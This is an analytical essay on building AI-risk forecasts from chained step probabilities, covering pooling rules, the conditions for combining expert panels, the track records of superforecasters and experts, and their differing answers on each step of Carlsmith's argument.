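Suppose half of a population gives the first step a 90 per cent chance and the second a 50 per cent chance, while the other half gives them 30 and 10 per cent. The first half's forecast for the outcome is then 45 per cent and the second half's is 3 per cent, which average to 24 per cent. But if one panel drawn from this population forecasts the first step and another forecasts the second, the panels' averages will be 60 and 30 per cent, and the product is 18 per cent.

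The missing 6 percentage points are the covariance between the two answers. People who find the first step likely also find the second likely, and averaging each step separately ignores this. If people who found one step likely found the other unlikely, multiplying the separate panels' averages would give a higher figure than averaging each person's own product.

The higher figure, 24 per cent, is right if each half of the population is equally likely to be right. If the first step then happens, the half that gave it 90 per cent becomes three times as likely to be right as the half that gave it 30 per cent. The probability of the second step should therefore be three-quarters of 50 per cent plus one-quarter of 10 per cent, which is 40 per cent. Multiplying this by the 60 per cent probability of the first step gives 24 per cent. The second panel's average will be too low even if all its members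 correctly assumed that the first step happened, because nobody has given more weight to the members whose view of the world that event would support.

The size of the gap depends on the pooling rule, the method for combining many answers into one. One rule is the geometric mean, which multiplies the n answers and takes the nth root. Another converts the probabilities to odds, takes the geometric mean of the odds, and converts the result back to a probability.

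| Pooling rule | Multiply first, then pool | Pool each step, then multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 24.0% | 18.0% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 13.7% | 16.6% |

With geometric means of probabilities, the order makes no difference, because both calculations multiply the same four numbers and take the same root. But the two possible outcomes then don't add up to 100 per cent, since this method gives an 11.6 per cent chance that the outcome will happen and a 73.0 per cent chance that it will not. Taking geometric means of odds instead fixes this, but the order then matters again, and this time separate panels give the higher answer.

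Medians can also produce a gap in either direction. If three people give two steps probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, 50 and 50 per cent, and 10 and 90 per cent, the median of their products is 9 per cent, while the product of their medians is 25 per cent. The two calculations agree if the people's estimates fall in the same order, from lowest to highest, on both steps.

The pooling rule can therefore change the answer by a factor of two even if every expert's estimates stay the same. To compare a matched chain with a single panel fairly, researchers need to pool both in the same way and order. Otherwise they may credit expertise for a difference caused by the arithmetic.

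### When separate judgments form one model

Multiplying probabilities from separate panels may produce a probability that no rational person could hold given what the panels know. In *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems*, the statisticians Smith, Barons and Leonelli (2015) work out conditions under which a rational person could hold the result. Their work grew out of a European system for managing nuclear accidents, in which separate modules covered areas such as the release of radiation, its spread and its effects on health. The modules passed on their average predictions without the uncertainty, a practice Smith and colleagues consider very misleading. They later worked on food poverty in Britain, where the panels include crop scientists, supply-chain experts, nutritionists and sociologists.

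In the theory, an imaginary person called the "supraBayesian" adopts each panel's beliefs about that panel's subject. If this person's beliefs are consistent with one another, and stay consistent when each panel updates separately on new evidence, the panels can work separately and get the same result as one person who had seen all the evidence.

Smith and colleagues require the panels to agree first on which decisions are under consideration, on the general form of the values used to judge the results, and on which variables describe the problem and how they depend on one another. The panels do not have to agree on any probabilities. *A conditional independence framework for coherent modularized inference* (Leonelli, Barons and Smith, 2018) explains that a forecast with no decision attached requires agreement only on the variables and their dependence. For an AI risk chain, this means the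 panels must accept the same list of steps, the same definitions and the same account of which steps influence which.

Panels also need to defer to one another. In *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* (2020), each panel adopts the other panels' models, reasoning and evaluations in those panels' areas of expertise. This is easier when everyone agrees on who knows a subject best, such as nutritionists on nutrition. But in Carlsmith's chain, generalists and several kinds of specialist could all claim to be the right experts for the same step.

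The other requirement is that the uncertainty about one step's probability be independent of the uncertainty about another's. The events themselves can depend on each other, because the conditional questions already allow for that. Suppose the capability panel learned that the right answer to its step was 90 per cent and not 50. If the harm panel would then want to change its own answer, the uncertainties about the two steps are not independent.

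Leonelli and colleagues prove that four conditions are together sufficient once the panels agree on the structure. The conditions apply to "admissible" evidence, meaning evidence the panels have agreed is good enough to use.

| Condition | What it requires | How an AI risk forecast could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Delegable | Everything relevant to a step is either common to all panels or in the hands of a panel that uses it for its own step. | The capability panel knows of an unpublished attack that bears on the misuse step, and nobody passes it on. |
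| Separately informed | The evidence a panel gathers for its own step does not also bear on other steps. | A report of a successful AI-assisted attack bears on capability, misuse and weak defences all at once. |
| Cutting | No panel has used evidence that another panel would also want for its own step. | The harm panel changes its answer because of a capability test that the capability panel has not seen. |
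| Commonly separated | Given only the evidence that everyone shares, the uncertainties about different steps are independent. | Everyone is unsure how fast AI will improve, and this affects every step. |

Leonelli and colleagues give an example of the error that can result from ignoring these conditions. One panel studies whether a food becomes contaminated and another studies the quality controls. The public is exposed if two events, one from each panel's subject, both occur. In a sample of 100 items, each panel sees only that its own event occurred 50 times, so it estimates a probability of 0.5. Multiplying the two estimates gives a 0.25 chance of exposure. But the full table shows that both events occurred in only five items, so the chance should be about 0.05. The combined estimate is five times too high even though each panel read its own data correctly.

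In this case, a conditional question would solve the problem. The second event occurred in five of the 50 items where the first occurred, so a panel that knew this would answer 0.1, and 0.5 × 0.1 is 0.05. But the second panel can only give that answer if it can see which items are in the first panel's 50, and that requires data from outside its own subject.

### Where AI risk breaks the conditions

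The hardest condition to meet is that the uncertainties remain independent given the shared evidence. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified, partly because AI capabilities tend to improve together. The number of pairs to check also grows quickly, from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten.

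New evidence can make independent estimates dependent. Smith and colleagues consider a case where the only data are counts of items that have poisoned someone. If 5 per cent have, contamination might be common and controls good, or contamination rare and controls poor. Anyone who raises the estimate of contamination now has to lower the estimate that controls fail, so the panels can no longer update separately. AI incident records often create the same problem. Jackson and colleagues point out that they tend to show that an incident occurred but not which tools or AI capabilities were involved, so they give the chance of the whole sequence but little information about any single step.

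Leonelli and colleagues prove that panels which start out consistent stay that way only if the likelihood of any new data splits into separate parts, one for each panel. They would keep evidence that doesn't split this way out of the formal model, so they want panels to agree in advance on a rule for admitting evidence, like the rules medical researchers use for systematic reviews. Panels can still use the excluded evidence informally, to check whether the model's results look reasonable. This could be a drawback for AI risk, because a strict rule might exclude many of the recorded incidents.

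Controlled experiments fit the theory better. Smith and colleagues show that randomised experiments can keep panels separate if each experiment fixes the earlier variables and measures the next one. Jackson and colleagues suggest trials with novice hackers, which come close to this if each trial mostly informs the panel for a single stage of an attack. A trial may still affect the other panels if the novices do so well that everyone revises their view of what AI systems can do.

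AI risk forecasters also disagree about how to structure a forecast. Some critics of Carlsmith's chain wanted different steps or a chain of steps leading to survival instead, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on which type of model suits which AI risk. Smith and colleagues warn of a related problem in food security, where oil prices and the weather affect farming, transport and household budgets. Panels on those subjects could base their answers on contradictory forecasts of oil prices or the weather. In an AI risk forecast, panels could contradict each other in the same way about the pace of AI progress or the cost of computing power.

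Some uses of a chain require less than the full set of conditions. *Coherent combination of probabilistic outputs for group decision making* (2017) derives milder conditions that suffice for ranking policies by their expected results. To get only a single probability for the final outcome, the average of the product of the step probabilities must equal the product of their averages, which is a weaker requirement than full independence. But an uncertainty that raises or lowers several step probabilities together violates even this. Leonelli and colleagues suggest that approximate methods can still work when the conditions fail, as long as someone keeps checking whether the agreed structure remains plausible.

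### Putting the dependence into the chain

A shared uncertainty can be handled by making it a variable in the model. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe a chain that multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability of harm if someone does. They recommend Bayesian networks to show how such events depend on one another. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect variables and each variable has a table of conditional probabilities.

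Suppose that slow and fast AI progress are equally likely, and that each panel answers separately for both cases:

| Pace of progress | Capability exists | Misused, if it exists | Harm, if misused | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Fast | 80% | 30% | 40% | 9.6% |

The average of the two products is 4.9 per cent. If each panel had averaged its own two answers, the results would have been 50, 20 and 25 per cent, and their product would have been 2.5 per cent. Dividing the question by scenario nearly doubles the forecast, and nobody has to work out in their head how much more likely fast progress is once the capability exists. It also reduces framing mismatch, because all the panels work from the same description of progress. However, it requires twice as many questions, and somebody still has to forecast the pace of progress.

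When forecasters cannot identify the common cause, they can use a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into one with a chosen degree of dependence. Touzet and colleagues consider copulas useful for modeling cascading failures, but note that choosing the right one can be hard. In a matched-panel design, it is also unclear who should choose the copula, because no panel has studied two steps together. Jackson and colleagues caution that the extra parameters may be so uncertain that including them defeats the purpose.

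A panel that answers every step provides some information about these correlations. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a model for which nine cybersecurity experts estimated every risk factor. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. One ransomware scenario alone had ten factors at five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to provide 50 sets of estimates, with reasons. Data like these can show whether experts who give high answers on one factor also do so on others. But nine experts are too few to measure this precisely, and the data cannot reveal an error that all nine share.

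A matched-panel design could provide the same information if a few members of each panel also answered the other steps. Researchers would use the specialists' answers for the forecast and the additional answers to estimate how the steps are related. They could also use the additional answers to check whether, for example, the economists and the machine-learning researchers had the same AI system in mind.

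## Which group forecasts which kind of question better?

Giving each step to specialists helps only if specialists forecast their own subject better than others do. Several studies have put the same questions about AI to subject experts and superforecasters, and enough deadlines have passed to compare their accuracy. Neither group has been more accurate overall. The experts did better on how quickly AI would improve at standard tests, and the superforecasters did better on how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory. On both kinds of question, both groups tended to be wrong in the same direction.

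### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, with deadlines from a couple of years ahead to 2100. They first forecast alone, then joined teams, read one another's forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations.

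The organisers could not pay participants in 2022 for correct forecasts about 2100, so they used "reciprocal scoring" for questions with deadlines after 2030. Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those who came closest got the best scores.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives these median forecasts:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
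|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' figure for extinction by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that, in percentage points, the groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give them for biological and nuclear risks. The institute's research director suggested in Rodriguez and Harris's podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), that this might come from different beliefs about how fragile the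 world is. If so, panels on AI misuse and pandemic response could share an error even if they had no technical subject in common.

A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' from 2 to 6 per cent. If nearly all the risk depends on AGI arriving by 2070, the implied chance of its arrival is about 23 per cent for superforecasters and 33 per cent for experts. The groups would then differ by a factor of 1.5 on whether AGI arrives by that date and by a factor of 6 on how likely extinction is if it does. These estimates are rough because dividing one median by another is inexact and fewer than 25 experts answered.

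The experts' higher estimates may partly reflect which experts volunteered and which stayed. Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risk, says the organisers recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and that the 14 biological-risk experts do not represent their field. Eight of the 14 were graduate students, and only seven completed the final survey. About 42 per cent of all the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken AI risk seriously, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

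Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap between the two sides. They think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, more so on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In keeping with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

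Some participants blamed the format. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waiting, often for more than a week, for comments from a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and forgetting most of the details in the meantime. The participant thought it would have helped if experts had concentrated on the questions they knew something about, which is close to a matched-panel design.

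Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predicted others' answers, do not show who was right about 2100. The people with the best scores gave lower estimates of risk. In the top fifth, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 per cent among superforecasters and 0.24 per cent among experts, though only five experts were in that fifth. But superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

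It is also unclear how literally to take these small numbers. Karger said in the interview that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. In the institute's separate survey of the public, asking for odds (such as 1 in 1,000) instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. Nobody had tested this on tournament participants, but an employee of the institute expected a weaker effect on them because the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

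### The first 38 outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve, even when the experts were answering in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or around the 3rd percentile.

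This is fairly close to a direct test of matching, because it compares specialists with generalists on questions in the specialists' own subject. The specialists had no measurable advantage, but there were only 38 questions, and better-chosen specialists might have done better.

The groups did differ on AI. The table shows the probability that each gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
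|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On each of the four rows, the experts gave the outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. One surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected, probably explains most of each result, so it is fairer to treat the four rows as a single result that favours the experts by a factor of two to four. Multiplying the four ratios would give a factor of about 65, but the rows are not independent.

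Experts' forecasts about climate technology were less accurate than superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

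Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between the groups. The median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by roughly one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. But the medians did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and there was only weak evidence that they beat a rule that predicted no change. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving trends, which suit such rules.

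Participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions, which covered topics such as benchmark scores and hydrogen prices, was also almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as everyone else. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use track records to choose a panel for the last steps of a chain.

### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

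As well as a step on a model's test scores, a forecast about AI misuse needs a step on whether the model's help makes a difference to people. For biology, one such step now has an answer. In 2025 Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates the use of AI in biology, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on laboratory work relevant to reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models, some without biosecurity safeguards.

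In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict, before the results were known, what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents (77) | 12% | 27% |
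| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The other 30 respondents were biosecurity experts, whose medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were therefore the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it was to learn. Experts have long disagreed about how much of biology depends on unwritten practical know-how, and these virologists may have underestimated it.

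The ranking is uncertain because the groups are so small. Parry and colleagues compared each group with the rest using t-tests, whose p-values give the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ. For virologists against everyone else, p was 0.065 for the forecast with language models and 0.179 for the one without. For superforecasters against all the experts, p was 0.239 and 0.727. All four values are above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers resampled the data many times, superforecasters gave the lowest forecasts and virologists the highest in more than 75 per cent of the samples.

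The list of the most accurate individuals gives somewhat stronger evidence. Parry and colleagues ranked all 77 participants by their accuracy on 12 questions. The top 15 included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the chance of finding no virologists in the top 15 would be about 1.5 per cent. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the cut-off is arbitrary, as the researchers admit, and a pattern noticed afterwards is weaker evidence than one predicted in advance.

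All the groups expected language models to help, but the trial found no significant effect. Its percentages correspond to five successes among 76 people without language models and four among 77 with them. Four successes in 77 are compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 13 per cent, so even the superforecasters' forecast of 16 per cent was probably too high. Their forecast of 8 per cent for the internet-only group was consistent with the result, as was the overall median of 12 per cent.

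Respondents who predicted this step best gave forecasts similar to everyone else's for the harm that might follow. Respondents also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3 per cent across all respondents and 0.18 per cent among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, a small difference given how widely individual answers varied. Of the 65 respondents who returned after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it.

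### Forecasts since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and the public every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute has not yet published an overall accuracy score for each group, but every group's forecasts have already proved inaccurate on several questions.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the model had solved five of only 15 problems, and that earlier models had together already solved three. The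 jump was therefore smaller than it looks, but the score still reached the level that the median expert had predicted for the end of 2030.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of the software tasks that AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluator METR reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The choice of group would have made almost no difference to this step of a risk forecast.

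*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between them, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. On the programming benchmark, a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60 per cent by 2030, far above the median expert's forecast. The choice of individual forecasters could matter more than their profession.

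Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts from several groups, including his own as a member of LEAP. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd put it at $100 billion by July.

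Forecasters made their largest errors on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. LEAP's median expert later gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, had given a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027.

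A different kind of panel forecast benchmarks considerably better. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 of its readers and followers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes them as mostly junior people with some experience of AI, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
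|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath result allows a rough comparison with LEAP. The AI Digest's 421 respondents predicted a score of 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right. Todd made his forecast later, in August 2025, and predicted 32 per cent by the end of 2026. Most LEAP panellists predicted a lower score than he did. By September 2026 the best score was 94 per cent. The AI Digest's respondents followed AI closely and expected it to move fast, but they lacked a professor's knowledge and, for the most part, a superforecaster's record.

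However, survey respondents who thought human-level machines would arrive by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others and were about as accurate or slightly less accurate.

### Older comparisons

Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical and economic questions with deadlines within a year or two. According to Karger, the Good Judgment Project's government-funded tournaments showed that ordinary people could forecast as accurately as experts in some fields, and perhaps more so. The best-known claim from this work is that superforecasters beat American intelligence analysts by about 30 per cent. The analysts' forecasts came from an internal prediction market, and nobody knows how well its traders represented the intelligence agencies' best experts. Access to secret information may even have made their forecasts worse, because people tend to overvalue it.

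Selection is a more general problem. Only the superforecasters had to forecast well to qualify, so comparing them with experts means comparing the best forecasters in one population with roughly average ones in another. The result is weak evidence of how superforecasters would compare with virologists or AI researchers who had also forecast well. That comparison would probably be more useful for building a panel, and LEAP may eventually make it possible, since the Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify LEAP's most accurate members. Future panels might also include AI systems, which probably now match superforecasters on a standard set of questions, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

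### Did the better group really change?

Experts forecast the AI benchmark results more accurately than superforecasters, who did better on the laboratory trial. This gives only limited support for assigning the capability step of a chain to AI researchers and the step about practical help to superforecasters, because the evidence comes from four closely related benchmark results and one trial, and the significance tests for the trial were weak.

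Another explanation, simpler than special skill, is that the experts expected more change in all these cases. They predicted higher benchmark scores, cheaper hydrogen, more carbon capture and more successful novices than the superforecasters did. Benchmark scores rose quickly, so the experts came closer on those. The other three changed less than people expected, so the superforecasters came closer. A group that always expects more change will forecast better whenever change is fast, even if it can't tell which subjects are about to speed up.

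LEAP gives this explanation some support. Experts and superforecasters mostly gave similar forecasts in 2025, and where they differed, experts tended to expect more progress. But the pattern has not lasted. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' rose less, from 7.86 to 8.06. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030. Giving that step to AI experts on the grounds that superforecasters are too cautious would therefore have produced the more cautious forecast.

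### Did everyone err in the same direction?

Experts, superforecasters and the public all mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks. The AI Digest's respondents were a partial exception, as they overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and were nearly right on two other tests. A clear exception outside the surveys is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, which described faster progress than what followed. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped to write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that quantitative measures had moved at about 65 per cent of its pace, and later raised this to about 75 per cent. A panel could therefore have overestimated progress, but few of the people researchers usually recruit would have done so.

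Forecasts of AI's practical effects show no such pattern. The trial suggests that people overestimate these effects, but several other forecasts were too low.

| Practical effect | Median or typical forecast | Outcome | Forecast was | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices who complete the core tasks with language models | 27% | 5.2% | too high | Parry and colleagues |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem, 2025 | 2% | about 0.6% | too high | Epoch AI |
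| Work tasks done with AI assistance by the end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% | too low | Todd |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too low | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI raises its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" in 2025 | 30% chance | It did | too low | Epoch AI |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the first, because both concern how much AI helps people with little training. Many of the AI Digest's respondents doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons, and according to Epoch AI they turned out to be wrong. Yet the novices in the trial got no measurable benefit. The trial used models from mid-2025, while the rating covers later ones such as GPT-5.2. The rating is also a company's own judgement of what a model could enable, whereas the trial measured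 how many people finished the work. A panel could easily forecast too low on one and too high on the other, so whoever writes this step of a chain has to choose which one to ask about.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. After seeing the trial's results, the median respondent expected 7 per cent of novices with language models to succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. Those numbers may be too low, since forecasters have tended to underestimate AI capabilities.

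Shared errors limit how much combining the two groups' forecasts can help. A weighted average of two forecasts always lies between them, so no mixture of the expert and superforecaster forecasts could have been above 8.6 per cent for the Olympiad gold medal or below 16 per cent for the novices with language models.

When a panel makes opposite errors on two steps, improving only one can make the overall forecast worse. Suppose the true probability of a capability arriving is 80 per cent and the true probability of harm given that capability is 5 per cent, for a product of 4 per cent. A panel that underestimates the capability and overestimates the harm might answer 40 and 10 per cent, and get the right product by luck. If AI experts then take over the capability step and answer 70 per cent, their answer will be much closer to the true value for that step, but the overall forecast will rise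 to 7 per cent.

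## What did different groups say about each step of one AI risk argument?

Improving one step can make the total worse, so it helps to know how much the total depends on who answers each step. Two groups, reviewers invited by Carlsmith's employer and a team of superforecasters, have answered every step of Carlsmith's argument on nearly the same survey. They largely agreed on whether dangerous AI systems would be possible and hard to align, but their estimates of what would follow differed by a factor of about 50.

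### Who answered

Twelve invited reviewers agreed to publish their answers, most of them in 2021. They include Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland, who have written at length about AI risk, and four academic philosophers, a software engineer on an AI research team and a computer scientist. Not all of the reviewers are AI experts. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, calls himself "less steeped in the AI debate".

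Open Philanthropy later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 for a review by superforecasters. Good Judgment recruited 21, ten of whom it classed as AI experts. They each worked alone in September 2022, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added forecasts. They made their final updates in May 2023. Changes in the forecasts between those dates could come from new arguments, new participants or new AI systems such as ChatGPT and GPT-4.

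Respondents read Carlsmith's report, commented on each part of the argument and gave a rough probability for each step. They could see Carlsmith's numbers, which probably moved some of their answers closer to his. Aschenbrenner accepted three of his six numbers.

### The answers

The table gives medians, with the lowest and highest answers in brackets. The medians for the reviewers and the two 2022 superforecaster groups are new calculations from the published individual answers. Some people skipped a step, and Soares used different steps after the first.

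| Step (by 2070, given the steps above it) | Carlsmith | Invited reviewers (12) | Superforecasters, AI experts, 2022 (10) | Superforecasters, non-experts, 2022 (11) | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems possible | 65% | 70% (10 to over 99) | 75% (9 to 91.5) | 60% (5 to 90) | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% (20 to 90) | 89.5% (30 to 100) | 82% (20 to 99) | 90% |
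| 3. Alignment hard | 40% | 57.5% (0.1 to 80) | 65% (37.5 to 100) | 40% (5 to 100) | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failure | 65% | 65% (10 to 95) | 13.5% (0.001 to 80) | 40% (3 to 100) | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 50% (under 1 to 95) | 13.5% (0 to 70) | 10% (under 0.5 to 40) | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% (under 0.1 to 98) | 20% (0.1 to 98) | 95% (5 or less to 100) | 40% |
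| **Product of the medians** | **5.1%** | **8.9%** | **0.16%** | **0.75%** | **0.21%** |
| **Median overall answer** | **5%** | **2.75%** | **0.15%** | **0.35%** | **1%** |

The answers ranged widely. On step 4, one superforecaster answered 0.001 per cent and another answered 100 per cent. Each group had only about ten people, so replacing one or two of them could noticeably change its median.

### The steps that carry the difference

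The reviewers' product is 43 times the superforecasters' final product. The logarithms of the steps add up, so each step's log ratio gives its share of that difference. A negative share means the superforecasters gave the higher answer.

| Step | Reviewers' median divided by superforecasters' (May 2023) | Share of the log difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems possible | 0.88 | −4% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 0.89 | −3% |
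| 3. Alignment hard | 0.99 | 0% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failure | 2.6 | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 10 | 61% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 2.1 | 20% |

Comparing the superforecasters' probabilities with Carlsmith's shows a similar pattern. The product of their probabilities for the first three steps is twice his, and the product for the last three is 1/49 of his.

Step 5 matters most. The arguments about it are mainly about power, so I don't think machine-learning researchers are the obvious people to settle them. Aschenbrenner gave the step 20 per cent, expecting rival states, other AI systems and control over computer chips to keep a misaligned system in check, much as competition restrains companies and governments today. Carlsmith replied that competition among AI systems would not keep humans in charge, just as competition among humans leaves chimpanzees powerless. Kokotajlo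 gave the step 95 per cent, partly because he saw many ways humanity might not get a useful early warning. Thorstad, one of the philosophers, gave the step 0.5 per cent because he doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent.

The superforecasters were split on step 6. In 2022, nine of the 21 answered 95 per cent or more and eight answered 20 per cent or less. The median of such a divided group can shift easily, and it fell from 76.5 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2023. Carlsmith regards the step as substantially a matter of ethics and was reluctant to defer to forecasters on it. A matched-panel design might give it to moral philosophers. Three of the philosophers among the reviewers answered 80, 90 and 98 per cent. Using 90 per cent for this step in the superforecasters' final chain would raise their total from 0.21 to 0.47 per cent.

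Step 6 also explains why the superforecasters with AI expertise had a lower total than those without it. The medians for the first five steps multiply to 0.80 per cent for those with AI expertise and 0.79 per cent for the others. Those with AI expertise thought a trillion-dollar failure much less likely, but their higher medians on the other four steps almost exactly offset this.

### Exchanging answers between groups

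Every group in the survey answered every step, so one group's answers can replace another's. The following exchange is a new calculation from the medians, made by neither Good Judgment nor Carlsmith. It treats steps 1 and 3 as technical, because they concern what people can build and how hard it is to align, and the other four as social.

| Technical steps (1 and 3) from | Social steps (2, 4, 5 and 6) from | Total |
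|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Reviewers | 8.9% |
| Reviewers | Superforecasters, 2023 | 0.18% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | Reviewers | 10.3% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | Superforecasters, 2023 | 0.21% |

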